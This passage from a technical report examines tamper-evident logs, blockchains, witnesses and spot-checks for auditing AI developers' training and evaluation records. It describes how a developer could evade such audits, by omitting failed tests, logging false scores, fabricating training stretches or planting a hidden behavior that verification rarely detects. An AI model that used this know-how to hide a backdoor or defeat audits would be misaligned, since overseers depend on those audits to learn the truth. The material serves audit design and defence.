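FlyClient can fail if nodes aren't required to check the roots. Bünz and colleagues had suggested introducing it gradually, with some miners adding roots and other nodes ignoring them. Nemoz and Zamyatin (2021), in *On the deployment of FlyClient as a velvet fork*, found that an attacker with a small fraction of the mining power could then join pieces of different chains and get light clients to accept fake coins or the same coins twice. A laboratory that publishes roots nobody checks could cheat in much the same way, without needing any mining power.

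Grin, another cryptocurrency, uses MMRs for the transactions themselves. According to Grin's *State and Pruning*, every node maintains three of them. One contains outputs, which are amounts of money that someone can spend. Another contains range proofs, which show that no hidden amount is negative, and the third contains kernels, which hold the signatures that authorize transactions. Grin's *Block Header* lists, among other fields, a root for each of these MMRs and one for an MMR of earlier headers. As in Zcash, the miner computes the roots and loses the block if it gets one wrong.

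Grin hides the amounts in its transactions but still checks them. Its commitments can be added together without revealing the numbers inside, and each block has to satisfy an equation that *Proving that a block is valid*, a post on Grin's forum, gives as:

Σ outputs − Σ inputs = Σ kernels + offset·G + 60e9·H

Inputs are the old outputs that the block spends. The kernels and the offset carry no monetary value, and the last term is the 60 new coins that the miner earns. The equation therefore balances only if the block creates no other money. This is the closest a blockchain comes to checking confidential records, and it works because the amounts of money must balance. An outsider has no such equation for checking whether 62% was the right score on a hazardous-capability test.

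Polkadot uses an MMR to send messages to other blockchains. Its software, described in *Crate pallet_mmr*, adds a leaf at every block, and the leaves commit to outgoing messages and other data. Validators compute the root and sign it. Checking all of Polkadot's blocks on Ethereum would be impractical, so the receiving program there checks signatures from a random sample of validators and then accepts any message with a valid inclusion proof.

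If enough validators signed a false root, the program on Ethereum would accept false messages. The validators would lose part of their deposits afterwards, but only if someone reported them. Snowbridge, the project that runs this bridge, has a program that watches for such fraud. Of the three networks, Polkadot is the most like a laboratory log with witnesses, because the person relying on the root trusts signatures instead of checking the history, although validators risk money and witnesses usually risk only their reputation.

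### The two settings side by side

| | Public blockchain | Laboratory log |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries | Many miners or validators | The developer |
| Who settles on one history | The network, by consensus | Nobody, unless outsiders compare heads |
| Which entries get in | Those that follow public rules | Whatever the developer writes |
| Who has the data | Every full node | The developer |
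| Cost of rewriting | About $20,000 for the last hour of Zcash's history | A few seconds of computing |
| Who can read the entries | Usually anyone | People the developer allows |
| Who can supply a proof | Any full node | The developer |

The MMR's own guarantees are the same in a laboratory's log as in a blockchain. Inclusion and consistency proofs depend only on a collision-resistant hash function and a head that the auditor has good reason to trust, not on how many computers built the tree.

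A light client gets its trusted head from consensus. An auditor has to get one from saved copies and witnesses.

One advantage of having a single writer is that a laboratory's signed heads can be final immediately, so a leaf that disappears after signing indicates a problem. In Zcash, two miners sometimes find a block at almost the same time, and nodes may follow one for a while before switching to the other. Lai and colleagues therefore include a procedure for deleting the newest leaves from the MMR, and Bünz and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the last few blocks.

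Zcash also starts a new MMR at each major change to its rules. By April 2026, it had done this four times since starting its first MMR. The hash of the previous block links the new MMR to the old one. A laboratory could link two logs in a similar way if it changed its hashing method.

#### Rewriting the past

Perazzo and Capecchi estimate that matching the whole Zcash network's computing power would cost about $20,000 an hour. Replacing the last hour of history, or 48 blocks, would therefore cost roughly that much, or less if the attacker were lucky. A company that trains frontier models could easily afford it. Zcash's node software won't replace blocks beyond a certain depth, so money alone isn't enough to rewrite older history.

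A laboratory can rewrite its own log for almost nothing, but an auditor who has saved an earlier head should reject any version that changes the records under it. To get past that check, the developer would need a hash collision, which it can't buy. Zcash nodes, by contrast, are designed to accept a replacement for recent blocks if it has more work behind it, so enough money will buy one. If a few diligent auditors hold a saved head, the laboratory records under it are harder to rewrite than the newest blocks of a small blockchain.

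#### Refusing a proof or losing the data

If a Zcash node withholds a proof, the light client can request it from another node, but an auditor can request a laboratory's proofs only from the laboratory itself.

An auditor who has saved a copy of the leaves can make the proofs without the developer's help, but the developer can still withhold or lose the records and their salts. The developer could deposit encrypted copies with an outside custodian, but it would also have to deposit the key with someone, because otherwise it could block access by withholding the key. Auditors would need to decrypt a few of the copies from time to time, since a custodian can't tell an encrypted transcript from random bytes.

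Putting hashes on a blockchain wouldn't preserve the records either. Polkadot's software keeps only the hashes of its MMR on the blockchain and stores the full content of the leaves in a separate database.

#### Rules for entries

Blockchain nodes can reject bad blocks because the rules are public and the evidence is in the block. A laboratory could build some rules into its logging software, such as refusing a score that has no earlier test plan. This would catch careless staff, but management could switch the rule off, and a witness who receives only hashes wouldn't notice. An outside party would have to read the records to enforce even a simple rule, so the laboratory has to choose between confidentiality and outside enforcement.

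### Proof of reserves

Many cryptocurrency exchanges already use something between a blockchain and an internal log. These private companies keep their own books but publish a commitment to them that customers can check. The practice spread after the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, owing customers money it didn't have.

Holloran (2026), in *Proof of Reserves*, explains the method with four customers. Alice has 1.5 bitcoins at the exchange, Bob has 2, Carol has 6 and Dave has 0.5. The exchange puts these balances in a Merkle tree in which every node carries a sum as well as a hash:

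```
                 total 10.0
                /          \
            3.5              6.5
           /    \           /    \
     Alice     Bob      Carol    Dave
      1.5      2.0       6.0      0.5
```

The exchange publishes the root hash and the total, and shows that it controls at least 10 bitcoins. Alice receives Bob's hash and balance, without his name, and the hash and sum for Carol and Dave together. She can check that the total includes her 1.5 bitcoins. She also has to check that no sum in her proof is negative, because an exchange could invent a customer with a balance of −5 to make its debts look smaller. Grin needs range proofs for the same reason.

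This works because Alice already knows what her entry should be. An outside evaluator that tests a model and sends the AI developer a report can likewise ask for an inclusion proof and confirm that the log contains that exact report. People outside the company can't check the entry for an internal test this way, because they don't know the result.

The method also depends on customers checking. If 1% of them do and the exchange leaves out 500 accounts at random, the chance that none of the 500 belongs to someone who checks is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. But an exchange wouldn't choose at random. Holloran points out that it could leave out accounts that people rarely open. An AI developer could use the same trick by logging every outside report and leaving out some internal ones.

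Even if every customer of an exchange checks their balance in its Merkle tree, the total covers only customers' balances. The exchange might owe a lender more than it owns, and the tree would not show the loan. It could also borrow bitcoins for the day of the report and return them the next morning. A developer's log can likewise omit a failed test while all its published hashes are correct. But a log guards against temporary borrowing better than a yearly snapshot would, because regular heads commit the developer to a history rather than only to its state on one chosen day.

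Each node in Zcash's MMR stores the total mining work of the blocks below it, and a laboratory might use similar sums to count failed tests. It could mark each failed test with a 1 and every other record with a 0, so that the root gave the number of failures in the log. A total of zero would then prove that the log contained no record marked as a failure, which an ordinary MMR can't prove without opening every record. The laboratory could cheat by marking a failure with a 0, and an auditor could look for this by opening a random sample of the records marked 0. The scheme would not detect tests that were never logged.

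In March 2023, the US body that oversees company auditors told investors that proof-of-reserves reports don't follow its auditing standards. Around the same time, according to Holloran, the accounting firm Mazars stopped working with crypto clients after one of them promoted a limited review by the firm as an audit. An AI developer could easily cause the same confusion by advertising an intact log as evidence that its models are safe.

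### Should a laboratory use a blockchain?

Putting a laboratory's full records on a public blockchain is a bad idea, even though the network provides much of a blockchain's protection against tampering. Test transcripts may contain dangerous information or personal data, and nobody can erase them once thousands of computers have copies. Encryption wouldn't help much, because a single leaked key would expose the records permanently.

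Most proponents want to publish only hashes. In *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) describe a system that logs how each piece of data was used in training, gathers the entries into a Merkle tree and periodically writes the root to a blockchain. They call the blockchain a "public notary" and argue that without it developers could quietly edit or regenerate the logs after training. But the root would also be safe from the developer on a witness's server.

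*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives a better argument for a blockchain in particular. Its system logs the actions of AI agents for use in disputes between organizations, such as when one company's agent delegates a task to another's and the result does damage. Each company would distrust the other's server. If they hadn't agreed beforehand on a log or a timestamping service, a public blockchain might be the only record both accept.

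The same paper tests whether the system detects a forked log, which is the basis of a split view. The system detected none of ten forks without the blockchain and all ten with it. This confirms that the log alone isn't enough to detect a fork, but it doesn't show that a blockchain is better than the alternatives, because the experiment didn't include witnesses, signed digests or a timestamping service.

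Using a blockchain is affordable if the developer publishes only heads. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation needed to write one root and estimated the price at about $6.90 on Ethereum, or a quarter of a cent on a layer 2, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. Fees vary a lot, but at those prices a year of hourly heads would cost about $60,000 on Ethereum or $20 on the layer 2. However, many layer 2 networks depend on a single company to put transactions in order. If that company has an outage, new heads have to wait or go through Ethereum directly.

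A blockchain still requires some prior agreement. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier has to know which contract (a program on the blockchain) and which account are the official ones. Otherwise, a developer could keep a second log under another account and show it to a different auditor. The parties also have to agree separately on who keeps the records and who may see them. The blockchain provides a shared place for the hashes where conflicting heads are visible, but someone still has to check for them.

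A contract on the blockchain could also do part of a witness's job by rejecting any new head that lacks a valid consistency proof. The contract in *Agent Flight Recorder* only stores each root with a link to the previous one. Hyperbridge already checked MMR proofs on Ethereum, so this is possible, but Hyperbridge's missing line of code is a good reason to keep such a contract small and test it thoroughly.

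A few independent witnesses would probably be enough for most laboratories, because the auditors and regulators are known in advance and can agree on a list of witnesses. Witnesses also cost little and routinely check consistency. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that when the auditors are agreed beforehand, a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain.

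Witnesses may be less convincing to someone who never agreed to rely on them, such as a foreign court that examines the log eight years later. The court might reasonably ask who chose the witnesses and who paid them. It would find a head published on a large public blockchain more convincing, and publishing one costs so little that a developer may as well do so in addition to using witnesses. The developer still needs the witnesses to prevent a split view, because a court ruling years later can't protect anyone who relied on a false log in the meantime.

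A permissioned blockchain, which only approved members can run, offers less. If a regulator, two universities and two evaluation companies ran one for a single developer's heads, they would be checking and signing the heads of a log with one writer, as witnesses do, but with more software to maintain. If they also stored the full records, the developer could no longer lose or withhold them, but five organizations would have its confidential data.

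A blockchain would make more sense if several developers had to write to the same log, such as a shared register of serious incidents. They would need to agree on the order of entries, and none would want a competitor to run the register. Even then, an independent body could run an ordinary log for all of them, with witnesses to check it, which would be easier to set up than a blockchain.

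## What to record about training runs and evaluations

A log makes later changes to a record detectable, but it can't supply details the developer left out. An entry such as "Score: 62%" is of little use to an auditor without the model, the test and the number of attempts. There is no agreed list of fields yet, but several recent proposals overlap enough to suggest one.

### Training runs

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a log that covers a model's whole life and includes human decisions, such as approvals and waivers, alongside technical events. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking whether a company trained a model as agreed, has the company commit in advance to the starting model, the data and the training rules. Together they suggest these fields:

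| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Parent run | Leaf of the record for the run that produced the starting weights |
| Starting weights | Hash of the file that the run began from |
| Dataset | Merkle root of the documents, their number, and the filters applied |
| Code and settings | Code version, rule for adjusting the weights, measure of error, batch size, stopping rule, random seed |
| Model checkpoints | Hash of each saved file, with its training step |
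| Compute | Type and number of chips, hours, total operations |
| Approval | Who authorized the run, and any exceptions to the usual rules |

A developer can't fill in all of this at once, because nobody knows the total compute until the run ends, so it should log one record at the start, one for each model checkpoint and one at the end. The draft specification *PALA-1 Audit Records* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026) similarly uses two records for any activity that lasts a while. If a run has a start record but no end record, an auditor can ask what happened to it.

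A released model usually comes from several training runs, such as a long one on general text followed by shorter ones that teach it to follow instructions. An auditor can start from the hash of the released weights and follow the parent fields back to the first run. If the developer left out a run, the next run's starting weights won't match any checkpoint in the log, unless the developer also recorded a false hash.

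Hashing a one-terabyte model checkpoint takes about 83 minutes on one processor core, at 5 milliseconds per megabyte. Software can do it in less than a minute by splitting the file into 100 pieces, hashing them on separate cores and combining the hashes in a small Merkle tree. The resulting hash identifies an exact file. Companies often convert weights to a lower precision to make a model cheaper to run, and the converted file has a different hash and may score differently on evaluations. The developer should log the conversion as a separate run, with the original as its parent.

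Teams also need to log figures that their tools already calculate. In the GitHub projects that Foalem and colleagues studied, 89% of the calls to responsible-AI libraries concerned privacy, but the projects didn't log epsilon and delta, the standard measures of how much a trained model can reveal about one person's data.

### Evaluations

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format and a public database for test results. It illustrates why the details matter with an older model, LLaMA 65B, which different reports scored at 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice test because the testers had used different harnesses.

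| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the exact weights tested |
| Test | Name, version, and hash of the questions |
| Setup | Prompts, tools, harness version, sampling settings, time limits |
| Attempts | Number of tries per question, and how the developer combined them |
| Transcripts | Hash of everything the model wrote and did |
| Score | Each measure, its margin of error, whether higher is better, and who or what did the grading |
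| Evaluator | Who ran the test, and whether they work for the developer |
| Plan | Leaf of the test plan |

*Every Eval Ever* includes most of these, though many are optional. Each run gets a random identifier, so the database keeps both results when two runs of the same test disagree. The service that ran the model is missing from the records of about 99% of runs. Most entries come from published papers, so that figure reflects public reporting rather than what developers have on file. Records can be quite precise. For example, *Evaluation Cards* traces one in which the company Writer tested a Chinese model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, on hard science questions using version 0.3.0 of a harness called wasp.

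The format in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) requires the version of the test but makes a link to the questions optional. A hash of the questions is more useful for an audit than the version or the link, because a developer could change a question without changing the version number.

### From text to leaf

In the seven-record log, the third record is the hazardous-capability score. Suppose the harness writes it in JSON, a common text format for data. The hashes here are invented and shortened:

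```
{ "test": "hazcap-2.1",
  "score": 62.0,
  "attempts": 5,
  "evaluator": "internal",
  "model": "a41f...",
  "setup": "07be...",
  "plan": "c95d...",
  "transcripts": "3e80..." }
```

The plan field contains N1, the leaf of the test plan. The transcripts field contains N4, because the developer can compute a leaf before adding it to the log. The software then turns the text into a leaf:

1. Put the fields in alphabetical order, remove the spaces between them, and write each number in a standard way. The score becomes 62 instead of 62.0.
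2. Convert the text to bytes. With full 64-character hashes there are 373 of them, starting with 7b 22 61 74 for `{"at`.
3. Generate a random 32-byte salt.
4. Hash the salt and the record together, 405 bytes in all, to get N3 = H(salt ∥ record).

After the first step, the record looks like this:

```
{"attempts":5,"evaluator":"internal","model":"a41f...",
"plan":"c95d...","score":62,"setup":"07be...",
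"test":"hazcap-2.1","transcripts":"3e80..."}
```

(The real version is a single line.)

Without the first step, an unaltered record could fail an audit. A database might return the same fields in a different order, or 62 in place of 62.0. The leaf would then be different, and the auditor's software would report that the record had changed.

The rules in the first step come from *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, which defines a canonical form for JSON, or one fixed way to write any given content. Under the same RFC, software should write very large whole numbers as text, because they otherwise lose precision and the random seeds 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would produce the same bytes. The RFC also forbids repeating a field name. A record that contained both "score":62 and "score":26 would have only one leaf, but one program might read the first score and another the second.

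Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid some of JSON's problems by using a binary format, deterministic CBOR. An even simpler safeguard is to keep the exact bytes that the software hashed. *RFC 9901* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell), a standard for revealing parts of a signed document, does this by hashing the encoded text exactly as the recipient will get it. A developer that keeps the original files doesn't strictly need a canonical form, but using one takes little work and helps if a file is lost while its contents survive in a database.

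### Why the salt matters

Without the salt, an outsider who knew the other seven fields could find a whole-number score between 0 and 100 in at most 101 tries. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics* describes the same attack on a hidden age.

FG-Trac, Chen and colleagues' data-logging system, replaces each person's identifier with its plain SHA-256 hash. If the identifiers are names or patient numbers, someone who sees the log could hash a list of candidates and look for matches. A keyed hash would prevent this, because nobody can compute it without the secret key. A fresh salt for each entry wouldn't work, because the system needs the same code for a person in every entry.

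Whether to salt the leaves is less obvious for training documents. If the developer publishes unsalted leaves, anyone with a byte-for-byte copy of a text can check whether it was in the dataset. A novelist might welcome being able to check for their own book, which the developer may prefer not to disclose.

### Revealing one field

With a single hash for the whole record, the developer has to show all of it or none. To reveal only part, it can give each field its own salt and leaf, and build a small Merkle tree inside the record:

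```
                          R
                  /               \
            F1234                   F5678
           /     \                 /     \
        F12       F34           F56       F78
       /   \     /   \         /   \     /   \
      F1   F2   F3   F4       F5   F6   F7   F8
```

Each field is hashed together with its name and a salt. The hashes are numbered in alphabetical order by field name, so F1 is the hash for the number of attempts and F5 is the hash for the score. The record's leaf in the main log becomes N3 = H(salt ∥ R).

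To reveal the score, the developer sends it with both salts and three hashes, F6, F78 and F1234. The auditor computes R and then N3, and uses the usual N4 and N2 to reach the peak N6. The three extra hashes add 96 bytes to the proof, and the other seven fields stay hidden. The auditor's software should require exactly three hashes inside the record, so that nobody can pass off an interior node as a field.

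A score on its own can mislead. For example, the developer might reveal a score of 62% on a hazardous-capability test and hide that it was the lowest of 50 attempts. Auditors should agree with the developer beforehand on which fields it will always reveal together, including at least the model, the test, the number of attempts and the score.

A plain list of hashes would work almost as well as a tree for eight fields. Fett and colleagues use a list, which would take up 256 bytes here. A tree is more useful for transcripts. If a test has 1,000 questions, the developer can reveal the transcript for one of them with ten hashes.

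### What outsiders can still learn

A signed log head includes the number of records, so anyone who follows the heads can see how fast the log is growing. If 400 records appeared overnight, a competitor might guess that the developer was testing a new model. Heads published hourly would also show when the tests started and stopped.

The size of a record can also reveal something about its contents. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) points out that a large entry in a medical log may indicate a scan or a long clinical note, and proposes fixed-size entries. The leaves in an MMR are already all the same size, so the risk comes only from people who can see the encrypted records, such as an outside custodian. The developer can pad the encrypted records to a few standard lengths.

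To hide the number of records, the developer could add decoys. Fett and colleagues allow decoy hashes inside a document so that a reader can't count the hidden fields. In a log, a decoy that nobody can open would look exactly like a record that the developer had destroyed. A better decoy would be a real record containing the word "decoy" and a salt. Outsiders couldn't tell it apart from other records, but the developer could open it for an auditor.

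### Erasing a record

A developer may also need to erase records for reasons other than personal data. A contract may require it to destroy a supplier's trade secrets when the contract ends. The developer may also decide that a transcript in which a model gives working instructions for a biological weapon is too dangerous to keep.

In each case, the developer erases the record and its salt, leaving only the leaf. If the developer kept the salt, anyone who obtained it and guessed the record's contents could confirm the guess with one hash.

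Backups make records harder to delete, because old copies may be on many disks. The usual solution is to encrypt each record with its own key and destroy that key when the record has to be deleted, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. Engineers call this crypto-shredding, and the draft by Sparysh and Verteletskyi covers it too.

Bindschaedler and colleagues derive each record's key from a key for its batch, and each batch key from one master secret. This is convenient for audits, since the developer can hand over the keys for three records out of a thousand. But as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, destroying a record's key achieves nothing if the developer can derive it again from the batch key. Destroying the batch key doesn't seem to be enough either while the master secret exists. Separate random keys would avoid the problem, and a million of them take up only 32 megabytes,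 but the developer must then keep old backups of the keys from piling up.

It's also unclear whether destroying a key meets the requirements of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the answer depends on the jurisdiction, on how long the developer keeps the data, and on whether someone could link the remaining information to a person.

An auditor who finds that a record was erased can conclude that the developer had committed to some record at that position by the date of the head, but can't tell what it contained. If the developer logged a note saying it erased a transcript for privacy reasons, the auditor has only the developer's word for that, and the erased record could have been a failed test.

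Developers can make their deletions more believable in a few ways:

- **Erase as little as possible.** In the example, the transcripts are a separate record, so the developer can erase them and keep the score. The auditor can then confirm that the log contained a score of 62% but can't regrade the test.
- **Bring in a witness to the contents.** Before the developer erases a dangerous transcript, a reviewer with security clearance could read it, check it against its leaf and sign a short description for the log. This is probably the best evidence available once the text is gone.
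- **Log the deletion rules in advance.** An auditor has less reason to worry about a transcript that the developer erased under a two-year-old rule than about one that it erased a week before the audit.

The auditor can also ask for a list of all erased records and then request a random sample of the rest. If 3% of the rest were missing, a sample of 100 would include at least one missing record about 95% of the time.

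### Logging at once or in batches

A developer can log each record as soon as it exists, or collect records in a batch, build a Merkle tree from them and log only the root. Batching reduces the number of log entries and hides the exact number of records, but someone could change or drop a record before the software builds the tree.

Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated the trade-off between delay and cost for a system that records one event per second and writes the root of each batch to a cheap blockchain. With batches of 10 events, each batch stays open for 10 seconds, and recording 100,000 events costs about $23. With batches of 1,000, each stays open for about 17 minutes, and recording the same number of events costs 23 cents.

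The savings come from making fewer blockchain transactions, so they don't matter to a developer that relies on witnesses. Adding a record to an MMR takes so little computation that it makes sense to log each evaluation record immediately. Batches are better for records that arrive together, such as the answers to 1,000 test questions or the many small events in a training run.

### When a record counts as safely stored

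Logging software can report that it has saved a record when it hasn't. An operating system usually keeps new data in memory for a while before writing it to disk, and a power failure before then destroys the data. Beshane (2026) argues in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that the software must be explicit about when it guarantees that a record exists.

Beshane's prototype logs the decisions of a program that screens requests to an AI model. For each decision it returns a signed receipt, which includes a field for whether the record has reached the disk. The tests ran on a single Apple computer with four threads:

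| | Records per second | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt before the disk write finishes | 27,193 | 0.14 milliseconds |
| Receipt after the disk write finishes | about 242 | 16 milliseconds |

Waiting for the disk to save each record made the system about 112 times slower, reducing it to 242 records a second. That would be serious for a service that answers thousands of users a second, but it still allows about 21 million records a day, so an evaluation log could easily wait for every record. A training run that logged each document might have to save many records in one disk write and hold back their receipts until the write finished.

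The figures come from one machine and one simple screening rule. But they seem to have been measured carefully, since Beshane fixed the benchmark in advance and admits that the code released for an earlier version of the system didn't reproduce the claimed performance.

If a disk write fails, the prototype stops rather than skipping a number and continuing. After a restart, it discards a half-written record at the very end of the log but stops if it finds a gap or a damaged record anywhere else. If a program sends the same request twice because it never got a reply, the prototype returns the original receipt and doesn't add a duplicate to the log.

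One disk isn't enough for an audit because it can fail, and Beshane notes that the prototype can't detect someone replacing the whole folder with an older valid copy. A developer should treat a record as safely stored only when the record and its salt are on disk in at least two places and an outsider has a head that covers the record. The salt should reach the disk before the leaf, because if a crash preserved only the leaf, the auditor couldn't distinguish the record from an erased one.

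The harness should save each score to disk before showing it to staff, so that nobody can see a bad result and shut the harness down before the score is saved.

### What the prototypes record, and what they cost

Among the published prototypes, FG-Trac produces the most detailed training records. It logs a code for each person in the data, whether each item was for training or testing, and the main events of the run. It can also log how much attention the model gave to different kinds of data, and estimates of how much each training item influenced particular predictions.

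Chen and colleagues measured the cost on three small datasets:

| Dataset | Time per pass without FG-Trac | Time per pass with FG-Trac | Size of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 small images | 9.31 seconds | 9.47 seconds | 1.2 gigabytes |
| Brain scans of 871 people | 0.53 seconds | 1.31 seconds | 1.1 gigabytes |
| Brain scans of 582 people | 0.28 seconds | 0.83 seconds | 0.48 gigabytes |

Logging barely slowed the image model's training but made training on the brain scans 2.5 to 2.9 times slower. The models' accuracy hardly changed. The log took up about 20 kilobytes per image but 1.2 megabytes per person in the larger set of brain scans. At those rates, a log for a billion documents would take up between 20 terabytes and more than a petabyte. These datasets are far too small to predict how much time and storage logging would take for a frontier model. But most of the computation goes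 into the influence estimates, which an auditor doesn't need to check what data the developer used.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a training ledger meant to help buyers and sellers price data. For each training step or chosen model checkpoint, the ledger records the documents used, the validation-set results and a salted hash of the weights. A hash chain links the entries. The smallest unit of data the ledger tracks is a whole document, although the paper's subtitle refers to tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

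The ledger's dataset root covers the documents' IDs rather than their text, so unless each ID is itself a hash of the text, someone could rewrite a document without changing the root. It would be safer for a developer to hash the documents themselves, as Xu and colleagues do elsewhere in the paper. They tested their pricing method on only 12 training examples in each of three subject areas, with a very simple model, and they give no figures for the ledger's overhead.

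For a plain log of events, the overhead looks small. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. Ojewale and colleagues released a small library that developers can attach to a common training program with a few lines of code. It records the start and end of a run, model checkpoints, evaluations and human approvals in a hash chain.

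None of these prototypes uses an MMR, although ready-made code exists. *Crate moloch_mmr* documents a Rust library that can add records and produce inclusion and consistency proofs. The library is general-purpose, and the only storage it includes is in memory, for testing and small datasets. A few small open-source projects do use an MMR for AI audit records, but they fall far short of logging a frontier training run.

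As of December 2026, no frontier developer is known to publish the heads of an MMR or any other tamper-evident log of its training or evaluation records, though one may keep such a log privately.

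## Whether the records were true and complete when made

Suppose a developer did publish witnessed heads, and every inclusion and consistency proof succeeded for years. An auditor could still get the wrong picture of the model, for any of three reasons:

- The record is false. The real score was 62%, but the developer wrote 26% before the software hashed anything.
- A record is missing. The developer ran the test 20 times and logged only the run it liked best.
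- The record describes another model. The score is genuine, but the developer tested one set of weights and released a different one.

The proofs can't detect records that were false or incomplete when made, so the auditor needs other evidence, such as a repeated calculation, data from protected hardware or an outside count of the developer's computing. The log still helps because the developer must commit to its account before knowing which parts an auditor will check.

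### Repeating part of a training run

A false training record could leave out a dataset, understate the amount of training or describe a run that never happened. Repeating the whole run to check the record is too expensive, but repeating a short stretch is more practical. An auditor loads one model checkpoint, trains it on the recorded data with the recorded settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

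Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the settings, a list of the training examples it used in between, and hashes of those examples. A verifier repeats a stretch and accepts it if

distance(saved weights, repeated weights) < δ

The tolerance δ is necessary because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so even an honestly recorded stretch of training never repeats exactly.

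Jia and colleagues mainly had ownership disputes in mind. They expected that inventing a training history for a stolen model would take at least as much computation as real training. The same team, joined by Fang, disproved this in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) by producing histories that passed the check with much less computation. They blame checking only some of the steps, and the tolerance, because nobody knows how to calculate the right size for it. Proving that a check of this kind is secure would require solving open problems in the theory of how models learn.

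A log with witnessed heads would stop the thief, who can't insert checkpoints under heads that witnesses signed months earlier. It is less effective against a dishonest developer, which can log false details during the real run.

#### Checking which data the developer used

In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, turned to a question that matters more for an audit, namely which data produced a given set of weights. Their method relies on language models briefly memorizing what they have just read. For any training example, they calculate

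memorization = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

This figure, averaged over a stretch of data, is usually highest in the checkpoint that the developer saved right after training on that stretch, and it falls in later checkpoints. An auditor can therefore check whether each stretch of data matches its checkpoint by looking at 1% of the examples, without retraining.

The developer also has to derive the random seed for the run from the data:

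seed = H(H(d1) ∥ H(d2) ∥ … ∥ r)

Here d1, d2 and so on are the training examples, and r is a number that the developer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one document would change both, so the developer can't later find a more presentable dataset that fits the same checkpoints. Choi and colleagues suggest building the seed from a Merkle tree, so a developer could use the dataset root that it logs before training.

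In tests on small language models, the method caught runs that skipped part of the claimed data and runs spliced together from two others. Secret extra data is harder to catch, because the auditor can't test for memorization of documents it has never seen. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more data of the same kind to a stretch of training, or 5% of a different kind, the weights moved noticeably further than expected. They acknowledge that the method would miss a modest addition to a few stretches.

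This is a serious gap for a safety audit, because a developer could train its model on the test questions by hiding only a few thousand short documents. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because those data don't exist when the run starts.

#### Removing the tolerance, or tightening it

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how to do without the tolerance. The trainer and the auditor both compute with extra digits and then round. When a value is close to a rounding boundary, the trainer records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. In tests, this gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, so the two sides could compare hashes. If the hashes differ, a search down a Merkle tree of checkpoints finds the first interval where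 the runs diverged. "Optimistic" means everyone accepts the trainer's result unless an auditor challenges it.

The auditor has to repeat the whole run, and the file of rounding choices is very large. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it took up about 20 megabytes for each step of 512 tokens. At that rate, training it on a trillion tokens would produce about 40 petabytes. The auditor needed only about 20 of the choices in each step, so the file could be much smaller if someone learned to predict which ones those are.

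*OVIG* keeps a tolerance but applies it to gradients, the numbers that determine how each step adjusts the weights. Before the real run, its users measure how much gradients differ between honest runs on different chips. During the audit, they treat much larger differences as cheating. Each stretch of training has to start exactly where the previous one ended, and the last has to end at the delivered weights, so a company can't splice in stretches from another run.

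The *OVIG* experiments included an attacker that nudged a model toward chosen wrong answers while staying within the tolerance. On a language model with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, all of these attacks succeeded when the verifier compared weights, and none did when it compared gradients. A version of Choi and colleagues' memorization test missed 86% of them. The *OVIG* researchers implemented the rival methods themselves, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. *OVIG* also requires an honest majority on the audit committee, whose members can see the data.

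#### SciCheck and the arithmetic of spot-checks

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) combines a statistical test with rerunning parts of the training. A scientist experiments freely, then posts a blueprint that fixes the data, model design and training procedure. During the run, the scientist publishes a Merkle root of the checkpoints after every epoch, or pass through the data. A second scientist trains a reference model from the same blueprint, looks for unusual statistics in the first scientist's run, and repeats randomly chosen stretches of it.

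Nguyen and colleagues tried this on 2,700 training runs of three kinds of model, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). In some runs, a simulated cheat reversed part of the gradients, corrupted some of the training data, or skipped part of the run and made up the missing records.

SciCheck's F1 scores in the main experiment were 0.906, 0.966 and 0.976 for the three kinds of model. F1 combines the share of cheats caught with the share of rejections that were correct, and 1 is perfect. A checker that rejected every run would have scored 0.40. SciCheck wrongly rejected 4.4% of the honest runs for one kind of model and none for the other two.

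The statistical test contributed little. Made-up records copied from genuine training looked normal to every statistical detector the team tried, and only repeating the work exposed them. If a cheat fabricates a share *s* of the stretches and the auditor checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is at least

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If a tenth of the stretches in a run are fabricated and 30 are checked, the chance that at least one of those checked is fabricated is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the run. With ten checks, the formula gives 65%, and SciCheck caught between 51% and 69% of such runs, depending on the model.

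By the same formula, spot-checks work poorly against a small change. If the cheat tampers with one stretch in a thousand, the auditor needs to check about 3,000 stretches to have a 95% chance of finding a tampered one. Planting a hidden behavior in a model might take only one stretch, and in SciCheck's experiments ten checks would have found that stretch between 1.5% and 12% of the time.

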